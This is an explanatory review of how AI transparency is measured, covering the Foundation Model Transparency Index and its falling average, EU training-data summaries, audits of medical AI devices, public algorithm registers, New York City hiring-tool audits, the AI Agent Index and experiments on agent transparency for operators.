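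For the six companies without their own reports, the researchers also tested an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. It was better at collecting scattered facts about policies and use than at reading long technical documents closely. The researchers still had to check its findings, some of which were irrelevant. These results suggest that the manual search in 2023 also missed a fair amount of information.

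### Results of the three editions

| Edition | Companies or groups | Who gathered the information | Average | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | Amazon, 12 | Meta, 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The developers | 58 | Adept, 33 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (jointly), 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven developers; the index team for six others | 41 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | IBM, 95 |

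Companies have disclosed the least about how they build their models. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), companies averaged 20% on training data and 17% on computing power. In 2025, they averaged 15% on the properties of their data, such as its size and languages, and 26% on computing power. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about data, and that companies treat their computing power as a competitive advantage. These pressures alone can't determine what a company discloses, because IBM earned every point for information about how its models are built, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

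Companies publish much more about what their models can do. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer can't tell how much of a good result comes from the model having been trained on the answers. Four companies tested their model for risks before release and published the results at release.

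Firms that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon averaged 68, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. This is probably because business customers take on some of the model's risks and so ask for this information. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, even though both released their models' weights.

### Why the average fell in 2025

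The average fell from 57.93 to 40.69. An average like this can fall even if no company becomes more secretive. Suppose an index has ten questions, and companies A and B publish the same information in both years. In the second year, the designers replace four questions with harder ones and add company C, which publishes none of the information they ask for.

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
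| Year 1 | 7 | 5 | – | 6 |
| Year 2, with four harder questions | 5 | 4 | – | 4.5 |
| Year 2, with company C as well | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The average falls by half even though A and B have withdrawn nothing they published. The new questions and the new company each account for half of the drop.

The same can be done with the real scores, at least for the change in which companies were included, because nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions.

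| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

These nine developers account for a fall of 6.1 points, about a third of the total. The other 11.1 points come from the change in which developers were included. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6, while the four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5.

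The effect of the new indicators is harder to determine. The team kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often with stricter requirements. The stricter indicators may have lowered the scores of all 13 companies, including the newcomers, so the 11.1 points can't be attributed entirely to who took part. The 6.1 points also combine the effects of stricter indicators, real changes in disclosure, and the switch to team-written reports for Anthropic and Mistral. To separate these effects, someone would have to rescore the 2024 reports using the 2025 indicators.

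Some of the decline was certainly real. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. The fall in Mistral's score is harder to interpret, because the 2024 score was for an open model, Mistral 7B, and the 2025 score was for a closed one, Medium 3.

The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), is therefore right about most of the companies scored twice, but the 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much less they disclose.

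No 2026 edition appears to exist as of early December 2026. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the 2025 paper's journal version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

### What a point is worth

A company can earn a point without publishing the information that the indicator's name suggests. In 2025, Writer earned all five points for data on how people use its model, even though no company published detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Writer could do this because the scorers gave points to developers that said they lacked the information and named whoever held it. The rule is fair to a firm that sells to businesses and can't see how their staff use the model, but a reader who sees "100%" would expect usage figures.

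The average score for data labour, the work of people who write or label training data, also rose, from 17% in 2023 to 50% in 2024, largely because more companies said they used no outside workers. Among the 11 developers that did not say this, the average was 36%.

Yes-or-no scoring also does not capture differences in quality. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported training its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 of Google's. In 2025, it gave a total of "about 1,500 processors" and a rough split between the two makers. The second answer was less precise but earned the same score. Alibaba published working guides to one of the protocols that let its model operate other software, and it earned the same point as companies that only named the protocols they supported.

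A complete answer may still be useless to some readers. IBM answered the question about risk tests with seven figures, including 0.81 for leaks of personal information, on a scale where higher is better. A specialist could compare this with another model's result on the same test, but a bank manager would not know whether 0.81 was good enough for handling loan applications.

Equal weights are a choice too. Anthropic scored 46 in 2025 and DeepSeek 32, but the order depends on the subject:

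| Subject | Points available | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and information about the model | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Risks, monitoring after release and safeguards for deployers | 17 | 12 | 1 |

The total doesn't show that an engineer comparing how companies build their models would rank DeepSeek first, while a bank would probably care more about the second row and prefer Anthropic.

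EleutherAI made a related objection in 2023, arguing that the designers weighted the subjects by choosing how many questions to ask about each, without having to justify the weighting. By its count, only three of the 100 points were for access to a model's weights and training data, which many researchers consider the core of transparency. OpenAI's GPT-4 earned half the points for methods and basic model information, although EleutherAI found that OpenAI had published nothing of substance about how it built the model.

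### Gaming, and the designers' replies

The critics also expected companies to treat the index as a checklist and hire people to write something for every item. This would favour rich companies over small research groups, and the resulting documents might be of little use.

There is some evidence that companies write their reports to fit the test. Almost every answer in IBM's 2025 report follows the format of the examples that the team supplied, but the answers also include facts that few competitors publish. IBM put the cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer was the only other company to give a figure. In 2024, AI21 Labs and Writer disclosed for the first time the carbon emissions from building their models. Writing for the test can evidently produce real information, though a company may later stop publishing it, as AI21 Labs did when it gave no emissions figure for its 2025 model.

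The designers had acknowledged in their first paper that companies can treat transparency as a game, and that publishing information does not make a company responsible. Their main defence is that an index gives companies clear targets, helps employees who want to disclose more, and makes it easier for customers, journalists and governments to apply pressure. Bommasani and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an earlier index, which scored technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and concluded that the index had influenced the companies. Bommasani and colleagues accept that it is very hard to establish why a company changes its disclosures.

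The designers also defended individual scoring rules. When EleutherAI complained that BLOOM-Z had lost points on user data that nobody was collecting, they replied that they would award the points if the developer stated that no such data was being collected. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim every practice they might be asked about later.

Several changes in 2025 match the objections, whether or not the critique prompted them:

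- The team merged its separate groups of questions on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one. EleutherAI had complained that asking several questions about the same topic gave it extra weight.
- Developers that rent computers can earn the point for energy use by naming the provider that holds the figures, which EleutherAI had said they might be unable to obtain.
- To get credit for a reproducible test, a company has to publish the code and prompts.
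- A vague description of a model's capabilities, such as "text generation", no longer earns a point. The company has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

Lambert, one of the critics, was among the outside reviewers of the new indicators. The designers kept the yes-or-no questions and equal weights, which make the total easy to calculate and check. But a buyer with particular needs still has to choose the relevant questions and ignore the total.

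### A transparency score for German public bodies

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at Bundesdruckerei, a company in Berlin, present a benchmark they built to help German public bodies choose a language model. In their experience, those bodies often choose based on media coverage or a preference for German suppliers.

The benchmark tests how well 39 models summarise documents, answer questions and identify topics in German. It also rates them on four governance topics: false statements, energy use, the provider's transparency, and political knowledge and values. The transparency rating reportedly has 21 questions worth up to 42 points in total, with an average of 26.9 across the models.

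That average is 64% of the maximum. The 2025 index averaged 41%, but the two figures are not comparable because the questions differ and because Dalerci and colleagues score models, while Stanford's team scores companies. A provider with several models on the list would count several times in the German average.

The benchmark's main advantage for a deployer is that it reports transparency alongside performance and energy use. A tax office, for example, can see whether a more open provider's model writes worse summaries. Dalerci and colleagues found that no model was best at everything, so the office has to decide what matters most.

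They also checked the benchmark's statistical precision, the reliability of the language models that graded some answers, the influence of their private test data, the effect of rewording prompts and the accuracy of their energy estimates. The checks they list do not include a test of whether separate assessors would give a provider the same transparency score.

### Summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, foundation models) to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders find out whether a provider may have used their work, and enforce their rights.

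The European Commission's AI Office published a six-page template in July 2025. It has sections on the provider and model, the sources of data, and how the provider processed the data. The sources include public and private datasets, material collected from websites, user data and AI-generated data. The duty to publish this information began to apply on 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

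Blankvoort and colleagues devised a way to grade these summaries by splitting the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gives its name and, separately, its contact details. Each check scores 1 if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not. The checks are weighted by importance, and the assessor leaves out any that don't apply.

They group the checks by section and by six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up "transparency", while accessibility and comprehension make up "usefulness". The score for one quality within one section is in effect a weighted average:

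score = (sum of weight × result) ÷ (sum of weights)

Suppose a section has three completeness checks, with hypothetical weights of 3, 2 and 1. A provider that gets 1, 0.5 and 0 scores (3 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6, or 67%. With equal weights it would score 50%. Weighting therefore gives a provider more credit for answering the most important question, which the Stanford index can't do. But the researchers chose the actual weights without consulting copyright holders or the other intended readers.

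By January 2026, they had found four public summaries, along with a similar document from Microsoft that did not mention the legal duty. They had found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
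| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The scores do separate careful documents from poor ones. Microsoft's summary left out whole parts of the template, and the company answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it followed the law on personal information. The four good summaries show that providers, including small organisations with far fewer resources than Microsoft, can complete the template.

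Small differences between the grades mean less. According to the paper, the overall score is the average of the section scores. Bielik's transparency sections average 93.2%, but its published total is 88.0%, so the total must have been calculated some other way. Bielik received a B+, although its average is higher than the 92.9% that earned Apertus an A.

One assessor scored each summary and the other checked the score with the first. They recorded no disagreements, but they worked together, so this is weak evidence that two people grading separately would reach the same grade.

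A summary can also get a high grade without containing much information. Bria used only licensed data, so the template required it to disclose relatively little, and it scored 100% for transparency in six of the eight sections. An outsider also can't confirm from the document that a provider listed everything it used. To check this, a copyright holder would need some access to the data, or a regulator with the power to inspect it.

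Wan and colleagues expect the legal duty to raise scores on training data in future editions of their index, and they aligned their 2025 questions with the template. A rise in those scores would be evidence that companies publish more when the law requires it.

### From a developer's score to a product

If a supplier offers the bank a loan-assessment product built on IBM's Granite model, IBM's score of 95 does not show that the supplier keeps a log, tells applicants why the bank refused them, or has tested the product on loan applications. Another supplier could do all three with a product built on Mistral Medium 3, whose maker scored 18.

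The product's behaviour depends on many things the model's developer never sees. The supplier writes the model's instructions, decides which customer data to include and sets the score below which the bank refuses a loan. It may also train the model further or combine it with others. A finished loan product is further removed from the model than a hosted service is, and EleutherAI complained that the index already blurred the difference between a model and a hosted service, which can contain several models and extra processing.

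None of the 100 indicators measures whether a person affected by a decision can get the reasons for it. The closest indicator in 2025 is whether users can see the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. An applicant could not learn from this text which facts decided the case, since the supplier's own rules may have determined the outcome.

The 2025 scores apply to flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, but a supplier may use a smaller or newer model from the same company, with different documentation.

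Some of the individual answers are still useful to a deployer. The bank would want to know how the developer announces new versions, how long it keeps customers' data and what safeguards it recommends. In 2025, six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Meta, did not disclose how they number and retire versions of their models. A bank using one of these models might struggle to establish which version had assessed an application six months earlier.

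The bank can look up such answers in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), which collects the reports on all 13 companies. It should then ask the supplier which model and version the product uses, what the supplier has changed, and whether it will record the version with every decision.

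## Audits of deployed products and public registers

Some researchers have audited AI products that hospitals, employers and businesses already use, rather than the developers of the underlying models. They searched for the information that a law required or a guideline recommended. Such a search can show whether information exists where somebody needs it, which a score given to a developer can't. A failed search is harder to interpret because the information may not exist, a regulator or customer may hold it privately, or the rule that requires it may not cover the system.

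### Radiology software in Europe

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 AI products for radiology, such as software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms or tuberculosis on chest X-rays. All had the CE mark, which allows their sale in the EU, and were classed as medium-to-high-risk medical devices. The researchers took the products from an independent catalogue in January 2023, then collected what the 13 vendors had made public on their websites, in open-access research papers and in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices.

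The audit covered 55 questions about each product, including 15 from ALTAI, the European self-assessment checklist. Each answer earned 1 point if the information was fully available, 0.5 if partly available and 0 if missing. The highest-scoring product, the breast-screening software Vara, earned 33.5 points (60.9%), and the lowest-scoring, SenseCare Lung Pro, earned 3.5 (6.4%). The median score was 29.1%.

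The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals. These counts include products that gave only part of the information:

| Information | Products out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What kind of image the software needs | 14 |
| Results of performance tests | 10 |
| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Whether patients consented to the use of their data | 4 |
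| Harm that a wrong result could cause | 1 |
| How the vendor monitors the product for bias | 0 |

Vendors described what their software does and how accurate it is much more often than they described where it might fail. Even the better documents left buyers to notice some limitations themselves. For example, Vara's developers reported that they had excluded some older women for lack of follow-up data, but did not warn that nobody had tested the software outside Germany.

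The score also depends heavily on whether a company publishes research. The ten products with scientific papers scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and the four without them scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. Papers can go out of date, and Fehr and colleagues could not tell whether the documents they found described the current version of each product.

One person scored all the products, and another scorer might have found more or judged "partly available" differently. The scorer spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website, which is fairly realistic, since few patients would search for longer. The study left out papers behind a paywall, which many hospitals can read, and papers without an author from the company, which a cautious buyer might prefer. It also did not check whether the information was correct.

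Vendors may also give customers and regulators documents that the public never sees, so a low score does not show that the hospitals were poorly informed. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* (Fehr, Jaramillo-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier trial of the questionnaire that used answers supplied for each product. Its three medical AI tools scored 67%, 67% and 59%. Access to the vendor may explain part of the gap between the two sets of scores, but not all of it, because the products and some of the questions were different.

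The European database, EUDAMED, added very little. It listed only four of the 14 products, and only one of those entries had anything in the field for critical warnings. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, a study of software that finds and tracks lung nodules, likewise describes the database as unfilled and lacking detail on what products do and how their makers validated them. The study relied partly on information from vendors.

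*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, a Japanese study, examined the package inserts of 20 radiology AI products approved by the end of 2024. These inserts are the official documents supplied to users with a product. None gave complete demographic data for the test cases. In studies of the software working alone, sensitivity (the share of true cases it caught) ranged from 67.7% to 100%. A radiologist could therefore read that a product caught nearly every case without knowing whether those cases resembled their own patients. The manufacturers may have given hospitals more information in other documents.

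### Public summaries in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence behind many devices it authorises, so researchers can study many products at once. In 2025, researchers scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices for 17 kinds of information about how the manufacturer developed the model and how well it worked. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries gave no performance measure, and nearly half reported no clinical study. The average rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021.

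*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices and found the same pattern. The public documents did not describe the demographics of study participants for 95.5% of the devices and contained no assessment of bias for 91.3%. The researchers caution that a public summary may omit material that the manufacturer gave the FDA, but a hospital choosing between devices can't use evidence that only the regulator has seen.

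Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) looked beyond documents to check whether the evidence exists. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, they searched for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*, only 2.5% of the devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Three studies measured outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

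This measures public trial evidence more than transparency, because a manufacturer that openly stated it had run no trial would count the same as one that didn't mention it. The researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that the summaries didn't link. But the result suggests that some gaps in the summaries exist because nobody did the research, and better disclosure rules would not fill those gaps.

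The samples of the three American studies overlap heavily, so the studies are not independent confirmations of each other. The American scores are not comparable with the European ones, which come from different questions and a wider range of documents.

Longer summaries might not solve the problem either. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesize that an FDA summary can be full of technical and procedural detail but give outsiders few ways to judge whether a device is fair. They say this still needs testing.

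The FDA's list of AI devices is a public register of authorisations, so a product that the FDA has cleared in several versions appears several times. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counted 1,614 entries on 15 October 2026, or about 1,195 devices after removing duplicates. The FDA finds devices for the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and classifications, so a device may be missing if its manufacturer's summary never mentions AI. A hospital therefore can't take a missing entry as proof that a scanner's software contains no AI.

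### Registers of government systems

A government register is meant to let anyone look up which algorithms public bodies use and what for. The UK's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a two-tier template first published in 2021. Tier 1 briefly describes, in plain language, what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2 has fields for the owner and supplier, the tool's part in the decision, human review, the data, and the risks and how the organisation reduces them. Unlike the levels of IEEE 7001, the tiers don't form a scale of quality, because they serve different readers.

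In February 2024, the government required central departments to follow the standard for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held only 33 records in January 2025.

It is hard to say what share of the tools in use those 33 records covered. In a survey by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, 37% of the 87 government bodies that responded had deployed AI by autumn 2023. But some of that AI would have fallen outside the register's scope, and the register also covers algorithms that are not AI. Without a separate inventory of the tools that should be registered, readers can check the quality of the published records but cannot tell whether any are missing.

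The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022 that also takes entries from municipalities, which make many of the decisions that affect residents directly, such as those on benefits and permits. Because the register includes municipalities, the two countries' totals would not be comparable even if every organisation reported everything it used.

New York City publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools under Local Law 35. In a 2026 audit, the state comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson replied that the list published in March contained a record number of tools. Agencies could have been reporting more fully or using more AI, and the list alone doesn't show which.

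An auditor could test whether a register is complete by looking for tools mentioned in contracts, budgets or staff interviews and checking that each has an entry. If the auditor graded only the existing entries, an agency could get full marks for describing one harmless chatbot well, even if it left out the system that selects people for fraud investigations.

### Job applicants in New York City

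Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required private employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not limit how biased a tool may be or restrict the use of tools that do badly in the audit.

Each audit reports an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool favours people in different groups. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

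*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested whether applicants could find these documents. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for an audit report and a notice to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
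|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could buy the same software and only one would be covered, depending on how its recruiters used the results. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered, and outsiders can't see how it made that decision.

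Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for the audit.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends the notice to applicants by email or post.
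- It has published the document somewhere hard to find.

Only some of these would be breaches. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the search had missed. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs in order to comply. That company would look the same on a list of published notices as one that ignored the law.

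The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs, and might not represent shops or warehouses.

The search was a good test of whether a motivated applicant could find the information. Students looking for a notice clicked through an average of 17 pages, and those looking for an audit report clicked through 19. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity reports. Only 31% of the records that students thought might be audit reports actually were, and even those did not explain enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply.

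The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work in auditing said many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because it could be evidence in a discrimination case that might cost far more than the city's fine. The published audits are therefore probably unrepresentative of the tools in use.

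Gerchick and colleagues later searched more thoroughly, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report put the share using applicant-tracking software at over 98%. The law would not cover much of that software, so the difference between the two figures does not measure evasion. The search also showed that audits were poorly preserved. The city's enforcement agency kept no public collection of them, and employers or auditors sometimes replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so an applicant rejected the year before could lose the only public evidence about the tool used in that decision.

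Gerchick and colleagues also found that missing demographic data could change the results. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, there could also be 50 applicants who did not state their sex, 10 of whom advanced. If all 50 were women, 50 of 150 women would have advanced, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If all 50 were men, both selection rates would be 40% and the ratio would be 1. If an audit leaves out those 50 people, its reported ratio of 0.8 is much less certain than it appears.

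Official reviewers have also had trouble assessing the audits that companies publish under New York City's AI hiring law. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

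The department and the comptroller assessed the same documents and reached very different results, which shows that an official check on published documents can miss most of what another reviewer would question. The difference doesn't show that the requirements are impossible to assess reliably, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comptroller's 17 findings were potential breaches, and nobody had yet established how many were real.

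The city relied on complaints to find other breaches. Applicants were unlikely to complain about a tool they did not know existed, and the comptroller found that 75% of test calls about such tools to the city's helpline never reached the department. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These could show whether a company uses its software in a way that brings it under the law, which outside researchers can't determine.

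### AI agents and the businesses that deploy them

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks, such as ordering goods or updating customer records, with limited supervision. The AI Agent Index records what developers disclose about such products. In the first edition, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety. The second edition covers fewer products in more depth and uses different rules for inclusion, so comparing the two can't show whether disclosure improved.

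*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five agents that operate a web browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. It records 45 fields for each agent from public information and does not combine them into a score. It distinguishes "none found" from a confirmed absence, which indexes that award yes-or-no points often can't do.

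They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, separate from any for the underlying model. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

Nearly all the agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Those companies publish a fair amount about their models, but Staufer and colleagues excluded information that concerned only the underlying model, and 66% of the safety fields for the business platforms were empty. This rule makes the platforms look worse, but it is reasonable because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, its memory and what it has permission to change.

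For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documentation of whether the agent tells people by default that it is an AI. They conclude that most agents do not disclose their AI nature, which goes further than the evidence, because some of those agents may well identify themselves even though their documentation doesn't mention it. The researchers looked at public demonstrations where they could, but did not test the agents' behaviour experimentally.

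The business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer. If a bank builds an agent to answer questions about loans, the bank has to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. An audit of the platform's documents can establish that the bank is responsible for this, but checking whether the bank does it requires contacting the bank's agent. The AI Agent Index therefore examines something closer to the finished product than the Foundation Model Transparency Index does, but it does not establish what users of these agents are told.

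The same division affects what the bank itself can learn. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions and reasoning for ten agents, but could not tell whether customers of many business platforms could monitor individual tasks. HubSpot, whose platform lets firms build agents from templates, reported that an outside company had tested its security, but gave neither the method nor the results. The bank should ask for both before it lets an agent change customer accounts.

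A second person reviewed every entry, and the team had to resolve disagreements on only 37 of the 1,350 fields. The second reviewers do not appear to have started from a blank form, so this agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than agreement between two independent searches would be. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 companies or teams made substantive comments. Some of the missing information may therefore exist in documents the researchers never saw.

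### A search that a deployer can run

A deployer can adapt the Cornell students' method for its own system. The bank could ask ten people who had no part in the project to spend up to 30 minutes finding out whether a model will assess their loan application, what information it uses and how to challenge a refusal. They should also submit test applications, which the students could not do, because some of the information may appear only in a confirmation email or refusal letter.

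Unlike outside researchers, the bank knows which systems it uses and what each notice ought to contain. If eight of the ten people can't find the notice, the bank can check whether someone forgot to publish it, put it on the wrong page or gave it a title that applicants didn't recognise. It can then fix the fault and repeat the search with ten new people.

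## Experiments on whether people understand the system better

Someone who finds the bank's notice within 30 minutes may still misunderstand how the bank decides. To test understanding, researchers give some people more information than others, keep everything else the same and compare the groups. They may ask people to describe or predict what a system does, record when people follow its advice, or count how many correct decisions people make. Giving people more information can raise one of these measures and lower another.

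### Three kinds of information about an agent

Much of this research began with military systems in which one person supervises several robots or drones. In a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory report, *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed a model of what such an operator needs to know about an agent. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next. The examples in the table are invented.

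| Level | What the operator learns | An agent that directs vehicles | A system that assesses loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed action | It proposes sending a drone to the north gate | It recommends refusing the application |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The drone is the closest vehicle with enough fuel | The applicant's debts are high for their income |
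| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | The drone should arrive in five to seven minutes | The chance of default is between 8% and 16% |

Despite the name, the levels are different aspects of transparency, and an operator may not need all three. In an emergency, the proposed action and expected outcome may be enough. The level numbers also have different meanings in IEEE 7001, where users get reasons for the system's latest activity only at level 3.

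Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to make people trust an agent more. If an agent is unreliable, a good display should make its operator trust it less. They wanted calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is. For a loan officer who can accept or override a recommendation, there are four possible results:

| | Officer accepts | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
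| **The recommendation is right** | Proper use | Disuse |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Misuse | Proper disuse |

If the system recommends an amount, such as a credit limit, the officer can also replace a bad figure with another bad one. A questionnaire about trust can't distinguish these results, because an officer who accepts every recommendation and one who accepts only good ones may both report high trust.

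*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model by adding its levels one at a time. Participants played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for every mission an agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one with level 1 information, one with levels 1 and 2, and one with levels 1, 2 and 3. Performance and trust rose with the amount of information. Workload did not, although Chen and colleagues had warned that operators would have more to read.

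Each higher level was shown together with the lower ones, so the experiment couldn't show what level 3 contributes without level 2, even though an operator in a hurry would want level 3 without level 2. Each person also used all three displays, so someone who learned the agent's reasoning in one block might have remembered it in the next.

The model's developers report similar results elsewhere. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports that operators consistently did better as agents became more transparent, both with the vehicle planner and with a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two studies, adds that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further when the display included uncertainty, which is a sensible reaction to learning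 that an agent is uncertain. But the same research programme produced the model, the displays and the tests, and the displays were custom-made for each task.

Access to an agent's reasoning does not always help. Two experiments tested how it affects complacency, the tendency to accept an agent's advice without checking it. In the first, access to the reasoning made operators less complacent, but adding information that left the situation ambiguous made them more complacent again. In the second, where operators knew more about their surroundings, access to the reasoning made little difference.

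### A live view of a robot's decisions

Unlike a trained operator, a passer-by may not know what a robot is for. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested people who had never seen their robot. The robot, R5, was a small tracked machine that roamed a pen looking for people. Its software chose among six priorities, such as avoiding an obstacle, confirming a heat source was a person, or sleeping to save battery. A screen could show these priorities as a diagram and highlight the active one.

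In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, with or without the diagram. In the other, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol, with the screen on or off. Everyone then explained in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher who didn't know which group each person was in scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy.

| | Video only | Video with diagram | Robot only | Robot with diagram |
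|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
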